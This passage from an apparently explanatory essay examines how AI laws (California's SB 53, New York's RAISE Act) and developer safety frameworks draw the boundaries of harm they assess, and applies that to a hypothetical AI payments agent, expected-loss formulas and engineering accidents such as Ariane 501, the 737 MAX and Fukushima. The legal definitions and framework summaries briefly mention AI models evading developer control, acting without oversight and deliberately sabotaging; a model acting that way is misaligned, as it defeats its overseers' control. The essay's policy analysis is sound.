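- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyber attack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

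California's legislature excluded risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from the use of a model with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price also doesn't count as property damage, under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2025).

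Under the single-incident condition, losses from separate incidents can't be combined to reach the threshold. If a model causes $600 million of damage in March and the same again in September, neither incident reaches the threshold, although the total does. The law's definitions don't include "incident", so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether one flaw that causes a hundred stoppages is one incident or a hundred.

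It is also doubtful whether lost sales count as "property". The definition includes intangible property, but the merchants never had the money that shoppers didn't spend. An earlier draft, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covered "damage to rights in money or property", which might have given the merchants a slightly better argument. The same draft set the casualty figure at 100 people, so lawmakers later widened the definition for casualties while apparently narrowing it for property.

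The payments failure would fall outside the definition even if its losses were a hundred times larger. The model approved changes that it had permission to approve, so it didn't help anyone build a weapon, and it didn't commit a crime or evade anyone's control.

### New York's change of definition

New York's RAISE Act initially used a different test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that, for a person, would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It did not have to come from a single incident, so a year of small thefts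 might have counted.

Under this version, a developer would also be responsible for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", but only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or safety protocols. Suppose a group used a model to help make a weapon. If the developer had good reason to expect such use and had skipped an available safeguard, it couldn't have ended its assessment at the group's decision to misuse the model.

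The original version of New York's RAISE Act took effect in March 2026, 90 days after it became law, but about a week later an amendment rewrote most of it and postponed it until January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the new term's definition is the same as California's.

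The amendment removed the three-part rule on intervening people and a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers can still argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm, as they could under the original.

Whether an assessment must include harm that another person carries out now depends on the kind of harm. If a person builds a biological weapon with expert-level help from a model, the definition covers the resulting deaths. But it covers a cyber attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or has evaded control, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step appears to fall outside the definition, even if it does the same damage.

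Another bill, introduced in May 2026 and sent to committee, would have a state office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). Stricter standards would improve the assessment of catastrophic risks, but they wouldn't help the merchants unless lawmakers also changed the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The harms that developers choose to track

Developers also have rules that go beyond these laws in some respects. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches a "Critical" capability threshold needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI introduced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, has five tests for deciding which capabilities to track. The table applies them to the payments failure.

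| Test | What it requires | The payments failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | There is a path to harm, but not to harm this severe |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm | Probably passes, since testers could show the model faulty changes |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Fails |
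| Net new | An outcome that people couldn't achieve, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Probably fails, since human mistakes also stop payments |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Mostly fails |

The severity test alone would exclude the failure, because it would take more than 160 failures of this size to reach even $200 billion. The measurability requirement excludes harms that nobody has a good test for, regardless of their size. That makes sense for a framework built around test results, but it could leave out large harms.

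Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI now handles them outside its Preparedness Framework. A year later, it included manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework because the European code names it. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Readers therefore have to check both frameworks to find out whether OpenAI assesses a particular harm.

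The five tests may not last much longer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to Astra, a model that was close to the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met that threshold.

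By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before each stage from research to public release. These changes should help OpenAI better control the risks it tracks, but stricter reviews alone don't expand the list of harms it tracks.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely more on lists of named dangers. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. It also commits the company to report regularly on how the threats, the model's abilities and the safeguards relate to each other. The first version, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, about the same scale OpenAI uses.

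Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, analysts trace the main foreseeable paths from a model to "severe harm" and set thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need for each path. The company does not quantify "severe" or test separately for speed or irreversibility. Slow economic damage could therefore qualify in principle, but the areas the company has chosen are weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, AI research and models that resist human control.

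### How fully developers model the path to harm

The most detailed outside assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

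The median score for risk identification, which includes modelling how a risk turns into harm, was 16%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 47% by SaferAI's standard. Most companies worked from fixed categories such as weapons and cyber attacks, and scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they didn't already know about. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

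These figures measure what companies promise in writing, and a developer may do more modelling than it promises. The standard also comes from earlier work by SaferAI's staff, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. Several companies have revised their frameworks since they were scored. The finding about fixed categories is harder to dismiss. Ziosi and colleagues likewise report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company that checks only the categories on its list would have no reason to look for the payments failure before it happened.

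### The payments failure under each set of rules

None of the rules clearly requires anyone to assess the payments failure. The European rules on systemic risk come closest.

| Rules | Would anyone have to assess it? | Main reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Probably not | The agent is unlikely to be high-risk, and lost sales don't injure anyone | A high-risk use and a convincing link to fundamental rights |
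| AI Act, systemic risk, with the Code of Practice | Possibly, the model's developer | No minimum loss, but the risk must be specific to advanced capabilities | Evidence that the danger arises only with the most advanced models |
| California's SB 53 | No | The model did none of the listed things | Theft of the same sum in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Same definition as California's | Same as California |
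| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Too small, too slow and not new | A sudden, novel failure costing hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably not | Outside the named dangers | Deliberate sabotage by the model, on a much larger scale |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Probably not | Outside the chosen areas | A cyber attack with severe effects |

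Now suppose an unsupervised agent running on the same model steals the $1.2 billion from the same 40,000 businesses in one afternoon, so that each still loses $30,000 on average. If the theft was a foreseeable and material risk, it would meet California's definition, because the agent has taken property worth more than $1 billion in what looks like a single incident. The developer's legal duty therefore depends on whether the businesses lost the money to theft or to a year of stoppages, even though the difference may matter little to them.

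### Why the drafters stopped there, and what critics say

Fixed figures and lists of conduct make it easier for a company to know what the law requires and for a regulator to check compliance. California's lawmakers seem to have valued this certainty. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes factors that include how complicated it is to determine whether the law covers a developer or model, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those factors concern who has to comply, but the same reasoning supports defining harm clearly.

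Another reason for the laws' narrow scope was focus. Goodwin contrasts the catastrophes SB 53 covers with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. A developer with a limited number of good analysts might assess the risk of biological weapons less well if it also had to study every payment outage. Omitting a harm from these laws doesn't make it lawful. New York's amended act leaves all duties under other laws in place, and a merchant might still have a claim under a contract. But suing after a loss is a poor substitute for assessing the risk beforehand.

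Cost also influences where lawmakers set the boundary, and it is difficult to separate from politics. The California committee reports that, to answer opponents of SB 53, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, excluded losses in share value and narrowed several definitions. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on New York's 2025 bill, judged that the bill's drafters were already going out of their way to spare companies substantial costs, and lawmakers then narrowed it further. At least part of each boundary is therefore the result of negotiation and is weak evidence of where the harm ends.

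Critics object that such rules miss harm that builds up gradually or is spread thinly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that a series of smaller AI-related disruptions, none of which looks catastrophic by itself, could weaken a society until a further shock causes collapse. The objection also applies to much less extreme cases, such as the payments failure.

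The best reply is that slow harm gives people time to notice and correct it, whereas a pandemic caused by an engineered virus may not. That is a good reason to assess sudden and irreversible harms first, but people may miss slow harm unless somebody adds it up. In the payments example, each merchant sees only its own $30,000 and each payment company sees only its own stoppages. The model's developer is probably best placed to notice that these problems share a cause, but it may have no duty to look. Some slow harm is also permanent, since fixing the model won't reopen a shop that closed after a bad year.

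## Estimating what lies beyond the boundary

Assessors can test a stopping point, whether they chose it themselves or took it from a law or a form, by putting rough numbers on the harm beyond it. Many of the numbers will be guesses, but other people can correct a guess once it is written down. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast that damage will rise "significantly".

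### The omitted share

Srivastava's formula gives the expected loss from one kind of harm. To cover a chain of effects, the analyst estimates two things for each stage: the extra loss if the effects get that far, and the probability that they do. The expected loss from one failure is then

expected loss = P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + P₃L₃ + …

where Lₖ is the average extra loss at stage k and Pₖ is the probability that the effects reach stage k, after any barriers have acted.

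Suppose a serious stoppage always costs the payments company $1 million (these figures are invented and larger than the earlier ones). Three times in ten, the rollback script doesn't work quickly enough and merchants lose $8 million in sales. In one in 20 of those cases, the disruption spreads to suppliers and public services and costs them $100 million. The last column shows the effect of a common cause, such as a fault that also disables the merchants' backup card readers, that raises the probability of this spread from 0.05 to 0.5.

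| Stage | Loss if reached | Probability of reaching it | Contribution | Contribution with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company | $1 million | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2. Merchants | $8 million | 0.3 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| 3. Suppliers and public services | $100 million | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| Total | | | $4.9 million | $18.4 million |

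An assessment that stops after stage 1 counts $1 million of the $4.9 million in total expected harm, or about 20%. The omitted share, the fraction of that total beyond the terminal boundary, is therefore about 80%. With the common cause, the assessment counts only about 5%, so the omitted share rises to about 95%. Both omitted shares are minimums because the totals leave out any harm after stage 3.

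The analyst may have little idea whether the final probability is 0.05. If it could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, an assessment that stops after stage 1 counts only 11% to 27% of the harm, and one that stops after stage 2 counts 36% to 92%. The analyst can therefore reject the first boundary but can't yet judge the second. The analyst can also work backwards. Stopping after stage 2 omits less than 10% of the harm only if the final probability is below about one in 80. Someone who knows the merchants and their suppliers may find it easier to judge whether the probability is that low than to estimate it from scratch.

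As in the earlier example of the human check, a large omitted share matters only if counting the omitted harm would change the decision. Better reliability doesn't reduce that share. If the company halves the number of stoppages, it halves both the counted and the omitted harm, so the omitted share stays at 80%.

### How fast effects have to fade

People who stop early often argue that effects fade with distance, and the stage formula gives them a way to check. Suppose each later stage contributes at most r times as much as the one before it, where r is less than 1. Everything after the last counted stage then adds up to at most

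r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r)

times the contribution of that stage.

If r is 0.3 and the last counted stage contributes $1 million, all the later stages together contribute at most about $430,000. If r is 0.9, they could contribute up to $9 million. The effects fade in both cases, but an analyst who counted one more stage in the second case, saw a 10% drop and stopped could miss nine-tenths of the remaining harm.

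At r = 1, each later stage may contribute as much as the last counted one. Ten more stages could add ten times that stage's contribution, and the ratio alone doesn't limit the total because it doesn't limit the number of stages. The chain may still be short for some other reason, but the analyst would have to show that separately.

The ratio r is the probability of going on to the next stage multiplied by the growth in the loss. From the company (stage 1) to its merchants (stage 2), r is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. From merchants to suppliers (stage 3), r is 0.05 × 12.5 = 0.625. The contributions therefore rise before they fall, and an assessment that stops after stage 1 can't use the bound. If no stage after the third had a ratio above 0.625, those stages would add at most $2.5 million in total. With the common cause, the ratio from merchants to suppliers is 6.25.

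The estimate's weak point is its assumption that r holds at every later stage, including those nobody has examined. One falling ratio doesn't establish this, so the analyst needs a reason to expect the fall to continue, such as evidence that most suppliers hold enough cash to survive a month of late payments.

### Extending the boundary until the total settles

Nuclear engineers have a related test for deciding which accident scenarios they can leave out of a total. A fault tree for a reactor can contain more than 1,000 basic events, such as a pump failing to start. A computer has to find the combinations of events that would damage the core, and there are usually too many to keep. According to Dezfuli (1984), analysts at the time usually dropped every combination with a probability below a cut-off they chose subjectively.

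*What Have We Done Lately?* (Wood, Knudsen and Kvarfordt, 2018) describes how analysts can now test the cut-off with SAPHIRE, a program funded mainly by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. SAPHIRE calculates the frequency of core damage, makes the cut-off ten times lower, and calculates the frequency again. The user can set it to stop when the frequency rises by less than 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1%. The 2009 edition of the American standard for these assessments gives an example of a sufficient result: each tenfold reduction changes the frequency by less than the previous one did, and the last changes it by less than 5%. Anyone applying the 5% figure to a real plant should check it against a later edition, such as ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024).

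To adapt the test, an analyst can move the terminal boundary out one stage at a time until the total stops changing much. In the payments example, adding the merchants raises the total by 240%, and adding the suppliers and public services then raises the new total by 44%. Both increases are well above 5%, so the analyst should look at a fourth stage. If that stage adds $200,000, or about 4%, the analyst can reasonably stop.

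The analogy is weak in several ways. Lowering the cut-off only takes more computing, because all the combinations are already in the model. Wood and colleagues ran one model at 18 different cut-offs in about four minutes, or in 50 seconds when they split the work across five copies of the program. Moving a terminal boundary requires new evidence about different people, which may take months to collect.

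The total can also settle too early. If merchants lost only $100,000 in a stoppage, stage 2 would add just 3% and the analyst would stop, although stage 3 would still add $1.5 million. Before stopping, it is worth making at least a crude guess about the next stage. The nuclear test also keeps the endpoint at core damage, however low the cut-off is.

Nuclear analysts take another precaution that transfers better. Before applying the cut-off, they set the probabilities of human error artificially high so that they don't discard combinations of related errors before examining them. Suppose they model two mistakes by the same operators as independent, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The combination then has a probability of one in a million, which may be below the cut-off. But if the first mistake makes the second likely, the true probability could be hundreds of times higher. EPRI,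 a research institute for the electricity industry, has also proposed replacing very low calculated probabilities of human error with minimum values.

The payments analyst can do something similar by temporarily assuming that each barrier fails half the time. Stage 2 then contributes $4 million and stage 3 contributes $25 million, out of a total of $30 million. This shows that the barrier between merchants and their suppliers deserves much more investigation than it seemed to when its probability of failure was set at 0.05, though the total isn't a forecast.

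### When rare, enormous losses dominate

The stage formula uses an average loss at each stage. For some kinds of accident, losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous ones make up most of the average. A short record that includes none of these will give an estimate that is far too low.

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, found this pattern in 99 nuclear incidents and accidents between 1952 and 2009. Each had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. Among the larger losses, the probability that a loss is at least S is roughly

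P(loss ≥ S) = C/S^μ

where C is a constant and μ, the tail exponent, is about 0.7, give or take 0.1.

With that exponent, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare, because 10^0.7 is about 5. Each tenfold band of losses, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, therefore contributes about twice as much to the expected loss as the band below it. Raising the largest loss counted tenfold roughly doubles the expected loss. In the fading test, r is about 2 from one band to the next, so there is no bound. If the exponent were 1.5, r would be about 0.3 and the largest losses would add little to the expected loss.

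Sornette and colleagues compared these records with probabilistic safety assessments, mainly an American study from the 1970s. The assessments appeared to underestimate the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

They suggest an explanation based on a simple model in which an accident passes through a series of levels. At each level it continues with probability β, and the added damage is Λ times the damage added at the level before. The product βΛ is the same ratio r as in the fading test. For the safety assessments, the best fit was β = 0.9 and Λ = 1.05, which gives r = 0.945. For the recorded losses, it was β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, which gives r = 1.045. Differences of about 5% in β and Λ are enough to move r from just below 1, where the total damage from later levels has a limit, to just above 1, where it doesn't. The model's levels don't correspond to particular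 stages of a real accident, but the result is a good reason to distrust any fading argument that relies on r being only slightly less than 1.

The exponent is uncertain. The data came from archives and press reports and mixed different kinds of nuclear facility, and Sornette and colleagues don't consider them reliable enough to support policy recommendations. They also found no significant change over time in the relative sizes of losses, even though incidents became rarer after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette later studied a larger set of accidents and found that, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, moderate losses became less common but the tail became heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. At that value, each tenfold rise in the largest loss counted nearly triples the expected loss. The two studies aren't independent, because Sovacool had built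 the first database and Sornette had analysed it.

Capping the size of a loss and limiting how far an analyst follows its effects exclude different losses. The nuclear figures consist largely of property damage and lost production, so a billion-dollar loss may have occurred almost entirely at the plant. Likewise, an assessment that stops at merchants would include a disastrous outage on the busiest shopping day of the year but exclude a $50 late fee paid by a supplier. Heavy tails therefore don't show that distant stages matter most, but because of them the analyst should state the largest loss counted at each stage and check how the omitted share would change if that loss were ten times larger.

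### Outside barriers on automated trains

The probabilities in the stage formula depend heavily on barriers, many of which belong to other systems or organisations. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) shows in detail how to give such barriers credit. It covers automatic train operation (ATO) with only an attendant on board or no staff at all. Specialists from railways and equipment makers studied three software modules: one drives the train, one responds to incidents in place of the driver, and one collects data about the train and its route.

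For each function, the team first set a tolerable failure rate as if nothing outside the modules would help. A failure that could kill many people was allowed at most once in a billion hours, and one that could kill very few people at most once in ten million hours. The team then listed outside barriers and raised the tolerable rate to account for them. Some barriers are technical, such as the separate protection system that brakes a speeding train. Others are human, such as an attendant who checks that a train is empty, or physical, such as a flat track on which a train with its brakes off won't roll.

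| Function | Examples of outside barriers | Final tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Set the maximum speed | Protection system brakes a speeding train | None needed, as a failure has no safety impact |
| Control traction and braking | The same system; a lock that cuts traction while doors are open | Once in 10 million hours |
| Monitor the fire alarm | Fire-resistant materials; rescue points along the line | Once in 100,000 hours |
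| Start opening the doors | Train's control system keeps doors shut while it is moving | Once in a billion hours |

The credit given to outside barriers varies widely. Derailing a passenger train could kill many people, so a traction fault that could cause a derailment starts with an allowed rate of one in a billion. The outside barriers relax that rate by a factor of 100. The door function ends at the strictest rate, so its barriers led to no relaxation. A barrier that would check whether the train is lined up with the platform has been proposed but doesn't exist yet. The main document gives only these combined results, and an attached spreadsheet contains the calculation for individual barriers.

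The designers had assumed that the driving module could meet the lowest and cheapest grade of safety integrity, partly so that it would also work on trains with drivers. The team couldn't confirm this in the exercise, even when it counted outside barriers, so it asked for design changes such as extra barriers or supervision by another module.

All this credit depends on the barriers being fully independent of the three modules. As with the chemical plant's safeguards, the barriers must also be independent of each other for their failure probabilities to be multiplied. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), who present *ReSonAte*, a method for estimating the risk from self-driving vehicles as they operate, state that this requires that no two barriers share a way of failing and that no barrier's success depend on another's. If two barriers each fail one time in 100, independence implies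 that both fail one time in 10,000. But if one in 1,000 incidents disables both at once, they fail together about 11 times as often as independence implies.

Hartsell and colleagues partly deal with this by estimating each barrier's reliability under current conditions. In their example, automatic emergency braking becomes less reliable as rain gets heavier and doesn't work at all if the radar has failed. This method accounts for shared causes that the system monitors, such as rain, but not those nobody thought to include.

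In the train analysis, one barrier against a fire probably depends on a module it is assumed to be independent of. The barrier is the train's ability to keep running until it reaches a station or another safe place, and the team points out that the train may not get there if the driving module's control of traction fails. Europe's Rail lists the problem as an open point.

The team also had to recheck barriers designed for trains with drivers. When a passenger pulls the alarm on an ordinary train, the driver sees a light and hears a sound in the cab, and the train brakes after ten seconds unless the driver acknowledges them. The driver can override the brakes to avoid stopping somewhere dangerous. Without a driver, the alarm could go to a control centre, but the train may not have a connection everywhere on the line, and braking automatically could leave passengers in a tunnel with a fire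 on board. The team concluded that the existing rule doesn't directly apply and asked whether regulators could amend it. When the team couldn't tell whether another rule still controlled a hazard without a driver, it estimated the risk explicitly instead of relying on the rule.

For fires, the team proposed new barriers to make up for the missing staff, including safety cards like those on aircraft and better evacuation signs. The final failure rates account for both existing and proposed barriers, so some of the reduction in those rates may depend on barriers that nobody has built. The team asked the designers to confirm that each barrier is feasible and expects to revise the rates afterwards.

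The payments company could recheck its own barriers in the same way. When a bad change stops payments, the engineer on call may usually phone whoever approved it and ask what else it affects. If an agent approved the change, along with 300 others that night, the engineer has nobody to phone, and recovery will probably take longer. The company's past recovery times would then be poor evidence that only three in ten stoppages reach the merchants.

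## Engineering accidents in which effects passed the boundary

An analyst can't estimate the harm from effects that cross an assessment's boundary by a route the analyst hasn't thought of. In each of the five cases below, people had a reason for ending the analysis where they did, but the effects passed that boundary by a route the reason didn't cover.

### The next system misreads the failure: Ariane 501

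On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The main computer uses this data to steer the rocket.

Engineers had reused the unit's software from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that if the launch team halted the countdown in its last seconds, they could restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

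Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, a value that depended on this speed exceeded 32,767, the largest whole number the software could store in the 16 bits allotted to it. As the specification required for any such error, the unit reported the failure, stored a record of it and shut down its processor. Its backup, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

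The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. Aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart about 4 km up, and the wreckage fell across 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna. The European Space Agency lost the rocket and the four research satellites on board.

The specification covered the effects of a failure only up to the shutdown. Lions attributes this to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. Both units had the same software design error, so the plan shut them both down even though their hardware was working.

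The rocket broke up because the main computer misread diagnostic data, but the mission would have failed even without that error. Lions concluded that the loss was inevitable once both units had stopped, because the computer had no other source of correct data to steer by. The inquiry therefore recommended that such sensors never stop sending their best estimate.

Two tests could have exposed the problem on the ground. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but didn't, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The project could also have connected the two real units to its many simulations of the whole flight, which included equipment failures. It had planned to do this but dropped the plan in 1992 and used software stand-ins, partly because the test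 electronics weren't precise enough and partly because the units were expected to have passed their own tests already.

The flight simulation left out the real unit because the unit's own tests had covered it, but those tests did not include the flight's trajectory, so neither tested the unit under flight conditions. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

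If a monitoring tool crashed, the payments agent could make a similar mistake by treating the tool's last stored reading as the current state of the servers. An assessor can check for this by switching the tool off in a test and watching what the agent does.

### A person is expected to recover the situation: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, they added an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When just one sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches and the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

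Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It rated the hazard "major", two classes below catastrophic, and that rating determined how strict the design requirements were. After two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the reasoning behind the rating. It reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Federal Aviation Administration guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

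Boeing also checked the rating in a flight simulator. It moved the simulated tail as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, and told the NTSB that the test concerned pilots' response to the movement, whatever its cause.

This simplification was not sensible, because the causes did not all feel the same to the pilots. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake, to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots of the real flights therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, not just the one presented in the simulator, and the alerts pointed to different checklists.

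Three crews encountered the fault in service. The first, flying for the Indonesian airline Lion Air, noticed after several nose-down movements that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the motor that moves the tail, switched it back on, then switched it off again when the problem returned, and the crew finished the flight trimming by hand. On the same aircraft's next flight, on October 29, 2018, another crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes but did not keep up with the last few. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

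The third crew, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, apparently found the right switches. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. Based on the recorded data, the motor appears to have been back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total death toll to 346.

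Boeing's analysis stopped at the pilot, who it assumed would contain the failure. A more realistic test would have simulated the sensor fault itself, with all its alerts, using crews who didn't know what was coming. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany such a failure. The agency was working from preliminary accident reports and did not claim that a better test would have changed the rating. But three crews each responded differently, so a test with more than a handful of pilots would have had a good chance of showing that the assumed response was far from certain.

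Similarly, testing the payments company's human reviewer with one bad change on a quiet afternoon would show little about how the reviewer would act when four alarms are going off and merchants are calling.

### A common cause defeats neighbouring barriers: Fukushima Daiichi

Analysts have mostly assessed nuclear reactors one at a time. Sornette and colleagues object that this approach places a single unit in an ideal environment and treats the plant as essentially closed, even in a catastrophe. It leaves out what happens when an earthquake or flood strikes a wide area, as well as other sources of radiation, such as storage pools for used fuel.

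The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had six reactors on one stretch of coast. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off its outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. The cores of the three reactors that had been running melted over the next few days. The overheated fuel produced hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings of Units 1 and 3. The explosions scattered radioactive debris, and they damaged equipment that workers were setting up to cool the neighbouring reactors.

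Unit 4 was shut down for maintenance, with all its fuel in the storage pool. An analyst who assessed it alone would have correctly concluded that its core couldn't melt. But its building exploded on March 15, most likely because hydrogen from Unit 3 had flowed back through exhaust pipes that the two units shared.

Each unit had backup generators in case it lost power, and their number appeared ample. But they were all at one site on the coast, so a single wave could disable most of them together. Multiplying the reactors' separate accident frequencies, as if the accidents were independent, would have made three meltdowns in one week look practically impossible.

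The single-unit boundary also makes accidents hard to count. Sornette and colleagues count three to five core-damage accidents in the history of nuclear power, depending partly on whether Fukushima is treated as one or three. A frequency of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years would lead to about one over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. They warn that the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, but the comparison gives little reason to think the assessments overestimated the risk.

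The evacuation of more than 150,000 people caused further harm. Dozens of frail hospital and nursing-home patients died during or soon after the move, and authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the strain of displacement and disrupted care. That figure includes some people displaced by the tsunami rather than the reactors. By comparison, the Japanese government accepted in 2018 that radiation had caused one plant worker's fatal cancer.

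Even a full Level 3 study, which estimates how a release affects the surrounding population, might have missed most of these deaths. According to Sornette and colleagues, such studies can extend to 800 km, but they cover radiation received through breathing, eating and direct exposure. They count evacuation as a way to lower those doses. A boundary can therefore extend a long way and still leave out a whole kind of harm, in this case the harm caused by the evacuation, even though it worked as a barrier.

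An analyst could have found the problem at the reactors by listing everything the units shared, including the coastline and the exhaust pipes, and asking what would happen if each one failed or carried a hazard from one unit to the next. Evacuation planners could have compared the radiation dose a nursing-home patient would avoid by leaving at once with the danger of a long bus journey without medical care. Sheltering indoors until proper transport arrived would probably have been safer for some patients.

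### A state that is safe inside the boundary and harmful outside it: the drug cabinet

A drug cabinet that stays shut is safe from a pharmacist's point of view, since nobody can take the wrong medicine from it or steal any, but it isn't safe for a patient who needs a drug in the next few minutes.

Wears and Cook, in *Automation, Interaction, Complexity, and Failure*, describe an American hospital with 40 computer-controlled drug cabinets. Before releasing a drug, a cabinet normally checked the hospital's central system for a pharmacist-approved order. The hospital had switched this check off in the emergency department because staff there can't wait for approval. So someone had already recognised that a shut cabinet could be dangerous there.

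The central system crashed after an upgrade, and the pharmacy's computer operators began switching the check off everywhere so that the wards could still get drugs. This meant exchanging messages with each cabinet about every item inside it, and this time the flood of messages made the cabinets stop responding. The operators had assumed that the emergency department was unaffected because it didn't use the check. But a nurse collecting drugs there for a patient with severe breathing trouble found an unresponsive keyboard and the message "Printer not available".

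Staff searched other cabinets and treatment areas and found one of the drugs about 15 minutes after the crisis began. A pharmacist considered opening the frozen cabinet by hand, but the drawers had no labels and the computer that listed their contents wasn't working. Runners brought the rest from the main pharmacy one floor below. The patient had all the drugs after about 30 minutes, and the cabinet worked again after 45. Staff estimated these times afterwards. The patient survived and went home eight days later.

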